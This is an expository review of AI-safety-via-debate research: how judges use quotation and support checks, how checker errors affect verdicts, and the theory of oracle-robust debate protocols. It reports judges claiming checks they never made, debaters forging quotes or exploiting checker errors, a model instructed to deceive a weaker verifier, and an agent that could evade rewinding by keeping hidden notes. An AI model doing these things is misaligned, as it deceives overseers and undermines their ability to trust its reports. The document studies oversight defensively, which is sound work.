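Model judges did best in both debate and consultancy when they saw only the quotes, without the arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a bare list of quotes hard to follow. They also say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent an entire alternative story.

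Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, take the success of quotes alone as a sign that judges were helped mostly by checking quotations rather than by the arguments. They doubt that people supervising much more capable systems will have a tool as convenient as a quotation checker. This objection matters less for disputes about what a document says, where a search tool is easy to provide.

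Kenton and colleagues used the same marks on three reading tasks. The first used the stories from Khan and colleagues' experiment, the second yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and the third very hard science questions for which the debaters could read an expert's explanation. The researchers changed the word "quote" to "passage" in the instructions, because models told to quote often looked only for characters' speech and found nothing in articles without characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability acted as judges.

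Debate beat both consultancy and answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better with a debate than alone. But all four judges did best when they could read the article. A debate with verified passages is a poor replacement for the source when a judge has time to read it. On tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

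In another comparison, one debater defended the answer it believed, and its opponent had to defend the other answer. The first debater's choice was right on 88% of the reading questions. When it was wrong, judges noticed much more often than when a consultant defended its own choice unopposed. But they also rejected more of the right choices, and they were less accurate overall on the reading tasks. An opponent is most useful when the first speaker is likely to be wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

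A judge can also fail to use a correct objection that is already in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had chosen wrongly. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

### Judges that ignore the marks

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges given the original instructions accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to explain the verification marks more clearly and to say that text in ordinary quotation marks also counts as unverified. They also told the judge to consider, before deciding, whether verified quotes supported each side, and ended the instructions with a reminder not to trust unverified quotes.

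The researchers tested both versions of the judge's instructions on 150 questions by altering finished debates. In some debates, they changed the marks on one debater's quotes from verified to unverified without changing the words. Under the original instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Under the stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

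In the second result, the judge obeyed its instructions, as one would want, but a false label turned it against the honest debater's quotes, which were still genuine. A judge has to use the marks to get any protection from forgeries, but if it follows them strictly, it repeats every mistake the tool makes. Stricter instructions are therefore worthwhile only if the tool rarely rejects sound quotations.

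Under the stricter instructions, inventing quotes did not seem to help debaters win. Weaker debaters invented more of them. Khan and colleagues counted a quote as invented if it was longer than seven words and had nothing in common with the story. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotes and won more, and the researchers think its verified quotes were part of the reason. But the judge in these debates had a tool that flagged every fake quote placed in quotation tags. When nobody checks, merely appearing to cite sources can earn a reward, as it did from Naboulsi's scoring program.

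As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, so debaters told to write 300 words beat those told to write 100, even when the extra words added little. If a tool inserts the sentences surrounding a quotation into a debater's argument, the added length alone may make that side more persuasive. The tool should show this context outside the argument, in the same form for both sides.

Model judges also sometimes changed their verdict when the two debaters swapped places, and GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident even when it had reversed itself. Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that doing so did not change average accuracy and concluded that choosing the order at random was enough. For a single important decision, however, a second reading in the other order is an easy way to check whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

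### When a few checks are worse than none

In these experiments, software checked every tagged quote automatically. A support check takes more effort, so a judge may get only a few and have to choose what to ask. In 2026 a researcher tested this situation using three invented worlds, so that no model could know the facts in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a page on each world's states, history and unsolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions, each of which required combining several facts and had a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

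One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the state learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The argument for the wrong answer was that the state had lost its tin supply and the rival still controlled the mountain passes.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open-weight model, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 three-round debates. Both could read the description of the world. The judge could not, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement. This checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported the statement, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" if the text did neither. The researcher gave the same debates to two judges, one as large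 as the debaters and one much smaller, and varied the number of questions they could ask. The figures below show how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

With two questions, the larger judge chose the wrong answer in about 30 debates, compared with six when it had no checker. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance. The smaller judge also chose the wrong answer more often, but the increase after a single question is small enough to be chance.

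The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the checker and wrongly with it. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the checker wrongly answered "no". In one case, the text said that a state had paid a fine in iron, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute", which the text did not mention. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge stopped trusting a debater who had been right about the payment.

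In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, was correctly told "yes", and took this as support for the debater's whole case. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge might confirm that the rival kept the passes and conclude that the blockade had worked, although control of the passes does not show which economy gained.

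A short calculation shows how little a "yes" should count for. Suppose that 95% of an honest debater's factual statements are true and 80% of a dishonest debater's are, because even a dishonest case consists mostly of true statements. The checker is wrong one time in ten. The chance of a "yes" is then

honest: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

dishonest: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the judge began with no preference, one "yes" should raise her belief that this debater is honest from 50% to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.74), or about 54%. A "no" is stronger evidence, since an honest debater gets one 14% of the time and a dishonest debater 26%, but it should still leave her only 65% sure that the debater is dishonest. With a perfect checker, a "no" would make her 80% sure. A judge who treats a single "yes" or "no" as decisive is therefore overreacting. These figures are invented, though, and a statement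 on which the whole dispute depends would deserve more weight.

The experiment leaves much open because it was one small study, with debaters and judges far weaker than current models. Without any questions, the larger judge was already right 98% of the time, so the checker could raise its accuracy by at most two percentage points but could lower it by much more. By contrast, the unaided model judge in Khan and colleagues' study was guessing.

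The perfect score with twenty questions is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 39 debates. At the judge's error rate without a checker, we would expect less than one mistake in 39 debates, and a true error rate as high as 7% could still produce none. The figures don't show that a judge does better with twenty questions than with no checker. They do suggest that some of the harm disappears once a judge can ask enough questions to weigh one misleading answer against the others.

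### Judges that only appear to check

A judge may also report a check it never made. Elasky and colleagues studied this in May 2026 with programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so it could have tested every claim itself.

A reviewing model labeled a judge as verifying if the judge worked something out for itself, for example by tracing a program or constructing a counterexample. Repeating a debater's claim as though it were a finding did not count. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

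| Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges checked for themselves whether or not a critic had spoken, and debate made them more accurate than consultancy did. The last two checked less when there was a critic, and debate did not help them. Reduced checking was not the only reason, because their critics were no better than they were at spotting wrong answers. But when these two judges wrongly accepted a solution, they had almost always taken a shortcut in checking it, most often by restating the proposer's claims as if they had confirmed them.

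In one case, a program should have printed 1 when given the number 0, but it printed 4. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input but misreported its output. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, produced a table of test results in which the program printed 1 using a special rule for 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge then approved the program with 99% confidence.

Telling a judge to verify independently does not reliably prevent errors. The original instructions for the programming tasks told judges to work through a trace of the program, warned them that proposers defend their own work, and asked for a concrete failing input before they rejected a program. Some judges invented a failing input to meet the last requirement. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program over a bug that a line in the code already prevented, even though both debaters had described the program accurately.

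When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the same judge got better at judging consultancy and stayed about the same at judging debate. But gpt-oss-20B got worse at judging debate, partly because it began to return verdicts the software could not read. An instruction that improves one judge can therefore harm another. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it.

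The verification rates are uncertain because nobody had compared the labels from the reviewing model, Claude Opus, with a person's, and each rate for the programming judges rests on 51 to 89 verdicts. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain. We don't know whether judges behave the same way with documents, but nothing about the shortcut is specific to code. A model judge could also write that it had confirmed a sentence in the engineers' report without consulting the report. The record of what someone checked and what the tool returned should therefore come from the tool's log, not the judge's account.

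### Presenting the result

Judges can easily misread "verified" as approval of the debater's point. A more exact label, placed next to the quoted sentence, would be "These words appear on page 12 of the June report". Khan and colleagues varied the judge's instructions, not the label, so it is only a reasonable guess that exact labels help. But they take no extra effort, and they avoid a word that means more in ordinary speech than in the tool.

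For a support check, the judge needs to see the relevant sentence as well as the checker's answer. If she had seen it in the case of the fine, she would have known that the state paid and that the text did not mention a dispute, and she could have recognized the checker's "no" as a mistake about two words. The checker should answer "no" only if it can point to a sentence that contradicts the claim. If it finds nothing on the subject, it can say so, and the judge should treat that as a gap in the evidence rather than as a lie.

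Failed quotations need different treatment, because a warning works only if the judge acts on it. The tool can return a failed quotation to the debater for correction before the judge sees anything. If the second attempt also fails, the tool shows the judge a notice that a quotation failed, but not the quotation itself. This protects even a judge that would have believed a forged quotation. But if the tool wrongly rejects a genuine quotation, the judge sees none of it, so the debater needs a way to appeal, such as by asking for an image of the page.

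The display should not show a running total of verified quotes for each side. A total encourages the judge to count verified quotes, and a dishonest debater can raise its total by quoting true sentences that have nothing to do with the question.

### Choosing what to check

When software can check every quotation, nobody has to choose which ones to check. With support checks, the choice of what to check matters, and the judge is poorly equipped to make it because she doesn't know the document. In the invented-worlds experiment, both kinds of mistake began with the judge picking a poor question.

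It is usually better to let the opposing debater choose which claims to check. If A says that the engineers cleared the bridge for heavy trucks, B knows whether that is in the report and gains nothing by challenging a true claim, unless B expects the checker to get it wrong. A dishonest B might well look for true claims with awkward wording, such as "paid without dispute", hoping that the checker will wrongly answer "no". To prevent this, A should be able to divide or reword the claim before the check runs. A could then withdraw "without dispute" and keep the claim that the payment was made.

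Before anyone runs the check, the judge should also write down what she would conclude from each possible answer. If she would favor the same side after a "yes" as after a "no", the check isn't worth running. This would catch many true but irrelevant statements, because a judge who has to explain how control of the passes affects the two economies may realize that it has no effect. Elasky and colleagues suggest a related method, which they have not tested, where the judge compares the two sides' accounts of the problem and names the check that would best distinguish them. In the bridge debate, A says the engineers examined all six girders and B says they reached only two, so the judge would look up the sentence about access.

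### Deciding how many checks to allow

An exact search takes almost no compute and should cover every quotation. It is harder to decide how many support checks to allow. The experiment doesn't establish a safe minimum, and a limit of one or two looks like the worst choice when the judge picks the questions, because each answer then affects the verdict too much. It would be better to have the debaters list the disputed claims that would change the verdict, and to allow enough checks to cover them all. If that isn't possible, the judge may do better to decide on the quotations and arguments alone than to check an arbitrary few claims.

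The simplest choice for a short document is to give it to the judge. The descriptions of the invented worlds were about a page long, and every judge in Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks was most accurate when it could read the article. With a long report, the judge could read the few pages the debaters disagree about and use the checker for claims about the rest, such as whether the engineers mention the bearings anywhere.

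## What a debate still guarantees when the check makes errors

Theorems about debate define the right answer in terms of the oracle's replies, so if those replies are wrong, the protocol still works but finds the answer they imply.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the oracle to represent human judgment and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. A quotation check fits this description. In such proofs, the oracle's reply at a leaf is correct by definition, and the answers to larger questions follow from those replies. No step compares a reply with the document. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) likewise note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct.

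Theorists look for guarantees that hold for any oracle, including a faulty one, because nobody can write down exactly how people judge. An experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a guarantee covers. The oracle was the judge from the MNIST debates, which guesses a digit from six pixels. The experiment verified computations that consult this judge up to 67 million times, using a median of about 76 queries and accepting a chance of error of about one in a trillion. But an error here means an output that does not follow from the judge's guesses. The judge often names the wrong digit, and the proof does not correct those mistakes.

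The same thing can happen in the bridge debate. Suppose the bridge can carry heavy trucks if its girders and bearings are both sound. The June report and a load test each show that the girders are sound, and a repair record and a maker's certificate each show that the bearings are. Debater B argues that the bridge is unsafe and has to say which part is unsound. Debater A answers by citing one document about that part, and the judge checks only that citation.

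All four documents support A, but suppose the check wrongly rejects the June report because of a scanning error. If B names the girders and A cites the June report, A loses. If A knows which documents the check will accept, A cites the load test instead and wins. If the check wrongly rejects both documents about the girders, A cannot win. That outcome is correct given the check's results, because no accepted document shows that the girders are sound.

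The theory usually assumes that debaters know how the oracle will reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, debaters would predict its replies from what they learned in training. A debater trained against a faulty check would therefore learn to predict its errors too, and to argue for whatever the check accepts.

### One reply can decide the verdict

The bridge debate is a small version of the one in a proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026). *Debate is efficient with your time* counts how many bits, or yes-or-no values, a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The question is a circuit that combines many input bits through layers of AND and OR. One debater picks a branch at each AND and the other at each OR, until they reach a single input bit. The judge follows their choices to that bit and takes its value as the verdict. If she misreads it, the verdict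 flips, because the earlier moves only determined which bit she would read.

The judge has to read one choice for every layer, which is a lot if the circuit is deep. The paper's main result uses another method, in which Alice writes down the result of every step in the computation and Bob points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and its two inputs. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one step among about a million, because 2^20 is just over a million. With one bit for each of the three values, she reads 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit, so the number of queries grows logarithmically.

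Twenty of those 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. At most two of the others come from the source itself, and an error in either can reverse the verdict. Debate is still no less reliable than reading everything, since a judge who checked a thousand facts with a 5% error rate would make about fifty mistakes. The judge can take great care over the last check, for example by having several people read the original page. However, a dishonest debater helps to choose where the debate ends. If he can steer it to a fact that the check gets wrong, the check's average error rate is a poor guide to his chance of winning.

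Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads every bit correctly. They leave open how many queries a debate would need if it also had to consult human judgment.

### Resting a claim on many sources

A debate depends less on any one reply if its argument rests on many pieces of evidence. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is actually false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be false entries on her list, because the true share is no more than a half. Bob picks a paper at random from her list. His chance of hitting a false entry is at least

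(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know which entries are false, and he can repeat the test until he is confident.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and if there is only one, a random check of the 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of catching it. The protocol instead lets him show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he does, she loses immediately.

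Block sensitivity measures how easily errors can overturn a conclusion. A block is a set of answers, and it is sensitive if reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. The block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap. If Alice lists 66 of the 99 papers, reversing 17 answers brings the count down to 49. Her list contains three separate groups of 17, so the block sensitivity is 3. If she lists 50, the answer for each listed paper is a sensitive block by itself, and the block sensitivity is 50.

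Li and colleagues use a fractional version, in which blocks may overlap. Each sensitive block gets a weight, and the weights of all blocks containing a given paper may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the largest possible total weight. For the list of 66 papers it is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the literature grows. Bob's chance of hitting a false entry is at least 1/ρ. When some sources matter more than others, the same calculation gives the probability with which he should pick each source.

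A paper's correctness may be in dispute, so Alice may have to break the claim that it is correct into parts as well. After d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is 1/64, and he would need 293 attempts to have a 99% chance of catching her. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final checks in a full tree with 99 branches at every level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only put questions to the oracle and cannot use knowledge of how the oracle works.

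The rule against sensitive arguments excludes some correct ones. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest Alice cannot win by counting papers and has to find another argument. A contract claim that depends on thirty separate conditions has the same problem, because ρ is 30 when all thirty statements must be true.

### Adding errors to the example

The proof assumes that the oracle's replies are correct. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds errors to the case in which Alice lists two thirds of a large literature. It assumes one level of argument, a new random pick for each check, independent errors, and a judge who rejects Alice's claim if any check fails.

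With no errors, sixteen checks catch a lie with probability

1 − 0.75^16 = 99.0%

If the check passes 20% of false entries, each pick exposes the lie with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and sixteen checks catch it with probability

1 − 0.8^16 = 97.2%

If the check fails 2% of sound entries, an honest Alice loses with probability

1 − 0.98^16 = 27.6%

A false-pass rate of 20% hardly helps the liar, who has to get through all sixteen checks. But a false-fail rate of only 2% does serious harm, because one mistake defeats an honest debater. Over three levels, if the judge made all 293 attempts and rejected on any failure, an honest Alice would lose 99.7% of the time.

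Catching the liar depends heavily on the independence assumption. If every forged source passes the check, each pick exposes the lie with probability 0.25 × 0 = 0, so repeating the pick never exposes it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc derive bounds of this kind for a person who questions a single AI model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

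1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.75 and c = 0.8, this is 0.8, as in the example above. Multiplying the figures for all the checks gives the highest chance that a false claim passes every one. The chance that a true claim survives is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and that the person checks correctly. Neither result requires independent errors, but each bound has to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever has happened before.

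More checks therefore make both false and true claims less likely to be accepted. In one illustration by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, any number of checks from 2 to 11 keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and of rejecting a true one below 20%. In the example of the papers, however, the judge needs at least 14 checks to accept a liar at most 5% of the time, but can make no more than five if she is to reject an honest debater at most 10% of the time, so no number of checks meets both limits.

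She can avoid this by changing the rule for rejection, as these further calculations show. They use the same error rates of 20% false passes for the liar and 2% false fails for the honest debater.

| Rule | Liar caught | Honest debater loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checks, reject after any failure | 67.2% | 9.6% |
| 16 checks, reject after any failure | 97.2% | 27.6% |
| 16 checks, allow one failure | 85.9% | 4.0% |
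| 16 checks, recheck each failure and reject if it fails again | 93.9% | 0.6% |
| 32 checks, allow two failures | 96.8% | 2.6% |

Allowing two failures in 32 checks works almost as well against liars as the strict rule and does less than a tenth as much harm to honest debaters. Rechecking failures takes less work, because the judge repeats only a few checks, but it helps only if the second check can give a different result. The same search on the same garbled scan will fail again, while a person looking at an image of the page may find the sentence.

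Several weak checks can also be safer than one decisive check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare two ways of verifying a large matrix multiplication with the same total effort. A person who redoes the whole calculation once accepts a false result up to 6.2% of the time, because she can make mistakes even when the method is exact. Five quick random tests lower that limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true result from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures depend on assumed human error rates, and if the full calculation were easier, the single check would also meet the paper's targets.

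Sampling is impractical when a lie may be confined to one place. The paper's other example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, any one of which might be the only one broken. If the organizer checks requirements at random and each check is right 90% of the time, she needs more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%.

### Conditions that limit the damage

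Three lines of theory give conditions under which small errors in the replies have only a small effect on the conclusion. They differ in which errors count as small.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate models replies that vary, as when different people answer the same question differently, by giving the oracle a probability of replying "yes" to each question. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing each of those probabilities by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. For example, if K is 5 and no reply's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the final answer's probability changes by less than five points.

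Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would say the study has a clear flaw. If debater B objects, the judge asks raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. A quotation debate could treat ambiguous wording the same way. A would estimate what share of readers think that "no significant corrosion" supports "free of rust", and the judge would test that estimate instead of forcing a yes or no.

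The number of queries grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if the procedure is fairly insensitive to errors. The constants are also impractically large, and even with K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed reply. The protocol is meant to show how the work grows and should not be used to decide how many people should read a quotation.

More fundamentally, the Lipschitz condition depends on the largest error for any single question. If the check always passes one particular forgery, the error for that question is 100%, and the bound gives no protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works when the oracle is wrong on even a small or random subset of questions.

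Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) require arguments to be stable in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their protocol, first published in 2025, addresses a different weakness of debate, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may split a claim into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can find it. For example, Alice can claim that a huge number is prime by splitting the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but both may be unable to find an interval that contains a factor.

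In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each part a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false part. Alice tries to gain by pointing out where his estimates are too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, she cannot reliably gain this way.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are linked. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show a benefit, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion therefore has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. This worst case occurs when a random quarter of the supporting studies are wrong together 8% of the time. Independent errors at the same 2% rate would almost never overturn such a large majority. This ρ is the same quantity as in the protocol of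 Li and colleagues.

The definition in an earlier version of the paper measured how much the probability of each part changed given the answers to the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability that each part is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to show that an honest Alice can win. Without it, a dishonest Alice still cannot gain on average, but an honest one may lose. Both results assume that the final human judgments are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in those judgments to future work.

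*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) comes closest to what a quotation check needs. It replaces the two debaters with a single model, because debate assumes that the two are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The single model has to convince the judge that a computation is correct when the computation relies on an oracle, such as human judgment or the web. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The output of such a computation can be false only if more than that fraction of the answers are wrong, so a random sample of about 1/ε answers has a good chance of including a wrong one.

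The model must not be able to adapt its answers to the sample. In one version of the method, the model uses a hash to commit to the full list of questions and answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Guan and colleagues instead restore the model to a saved state before each question, so that its reply cannot depend on the other questions. This protection fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

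Robustness allows some answers to be completely wrong, as long as there are few of them. Alice's list of 66 papers survives any 16 wrong rejections, even if an opponent chose which ones. But the check's errors use up part of the margin that also protects against lies. If the check wrongly rejects five sound papers, an honest Alice can list only 61. A dishonest list of 61 needs only 12 false entries, so a random pick exposes it with probability 12/61, or about 20%, compared with 26% for a list of 66.

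Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a computation more robust by adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three readers each independently misjudge a paraphrase 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Redundancy can't help when every step of an argument has to be right and nobody can get a second opinion on any step. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that no efficient method of their kind works for all computations. The judge has to check every reply if the output depends on all of them.

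### Random, shared and adversarial errors

The same average error rate can be almost harmless or fatal, depending on how the errors arise. Random errors affect each check separately, as when a scanner occasionally garbles a word. Shared errors affect many checks at once, as when someone has altered the archive that holds all the sources. Adversarial errors occur when a debater learns what the check gets wrong and exploits it.

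The calculation below applies the earlier rates to all three kinds of error, again with a judge who rejects after any failure. In the shared case, the check passes every forgery in one debate out of five and rejects every sound source in one debate out of fifty, but otherwise makes no errors. In the adversarial case, the liar uses only forgeries from the one-fifth that always pass, and a dishonest opponent challenges a sound source that the check always rejects.

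| Kind of error | Liar caught, 16 checks | Liar caught, 100 checks | Honest debater loses, 16 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.2% | More than 99.9% | 27.6% |
| Shared | 79.2% | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More checks overcome random false passes, but they cannot raise the figure for shared ones above 80%. Shared false fails harm honest debaters less than random ones do, because the mistakes are concentrated in a few debates instead of spread across many. The last figure assumes that a wrongly rejected source exists and that the opponent can choose it. If a neutral party draws the sources at random, the opponent cannot keep choosing that source.

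Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, similarly distinguish noise from systematic error. They treat the human judge as an oracle whose answers vary, and explain that a procedure can overcome this variation by asking enough times but must also be robust when the human is systematically wrong. They say the UK AI Security Institute, in its outline of a safety case, and Anthropic, in its research agenda, have both identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

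People who check sources can make the same errors without any contact, because they share habits of mind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Three readers with the same bias give much less protection than the 2.8% figure for three independent readers suggests. Three copies of one model are likely to have the same problem.

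The evidence can also share errors. Suppose Alice's 66 papers draw on three datasets, 22 papers to each. One flawed dataset would overturn the majority. If each dataset has a 2% chance of being flawed, the conclusion fails about 6% of the time, whereas independent flaws in 2% of the papers would almost never overturn it. A quotation check won't reveal the problem, because each paper does report what Alice says it reports.

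In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this danger in AI safety research done by AI agents. They argue that it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. One reason they give is that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The stability condition partly answers this, since it limits the damage from linked errors when each error is unlikely. But the judge can't learn from it how likely the errors are, or that the 66 papers rest on three datasets.

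Adversarial errors are the hardest to bound. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc require their limits to hold against any strategy, including one in which the model gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. A success rate averaged over people or tasks does not establish such a limit. In their simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet's instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18. The difference could be due to chance, and neither result shows how often a model trained to deceive Haiku could succeed.

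The same pair did worse on harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, even though Sonnet was not told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. Repeating such a check would not help, because a pass is no evidence that the answer is right. Both models are several releases old, but any verifier could face questions just as far beyond its ability.

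Training can teach a debater to exploit a rare error in the check. If a check passes one kind of forgery that makes up 1% of the test cases, its measured error rate looks low. But a debater rewarded for winning may discover that kind of forgery and use it in every debate. The theorems do not rule this out, because a forgery that the oracle accepts counts as a correct answer.

The judge can limit the damage by making sure that no single failure affects enough sources to overturn the conclusion. In the bridge debate, this means checking the June report and the load test by different methods, so that one fault cannot cause both to be rejected. For the list of 66 papers, it means drawing on several archives. Suppose someone corrupted one archive so that every forgery in it passes, but that archive supplies at most eight of the papers. A lie needs 17 false entries, so at least nine must come from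 other archives. If the check works there, a random pick from the whole list exposes the lie with probability of at least 9/66, or about 14%, and 32 checks catch it at least 99% of the time. If the corrupted archive supplied 17 of the papers, all the false entries could come from it, and no number of checks would expose the lie.

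## Testing a quotation check before relying on it

How good a quotation check has to be depends on what people will do with the debate's verdicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a demanding use. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest, and the argument rests on four claims:

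1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The agent's error rate stays low while it is in use, because the training continues.
4. A small number of errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim holds only if human judges, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they want evidence that people's judgments contain little systematic error and that a model imitating those people adds little more. Trial debates could supply some of this evidence in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's judgments with known answers. But it is unclear how low the error must be, and Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

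A quotation check would supply one part of this human input, namely what a source says. To support the assumption, the check's developers would have to show that its results match the judgments of careful readers of the source, even on quotations that trained debaters have picked. They would also have to show that judges draw the right conclusions from those results. A quotation check should be easier to test than most human judgments, because the testers can read the source.

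### Building the test cases

A check can match words perfectly and still search the wrong version of a report, so each of the four assumptions behind a quotation needs its own test cases, both sound and faulty, as in these examples from the bridge debate.

| What the case tests | Sound example | Faulty example |
|---|---|---|
| The source | The only report, cited with the wrong year | A report that nobody wrote |
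| The words | A quotation with a harmless copying slip | A quotation with "not" removed |
| The context | A finding that the next page repeats | A finding that the next page withdraws |
| The judge's use | A relevant quotation that settles the dispute | A true quotation that has no bearing on it |

Invented sources need checking, because a made-up title may belong to a real paper. When Naboulsi wrote questions that had no correct citation, he searched four indexes for similar titles and discarded any question whose title was close to a real one. A program then compared the meaning of each remaining title with the top search results. In a trial, the program caught all 30 pairs of near-duplicate papers, but it also rejected three of six pairs that were merely related. Rejecting too many titles is better than missing a real paper, since the tester loses only a few usable cases.

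To test the judge, developers need whole debates with known answers. Some of those debates should be manipulative, because a test that used only plainly written ones would not show whether manipulation sways the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. The debaters had to keep to the facts of the story, but in most debates one side also used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning. This shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

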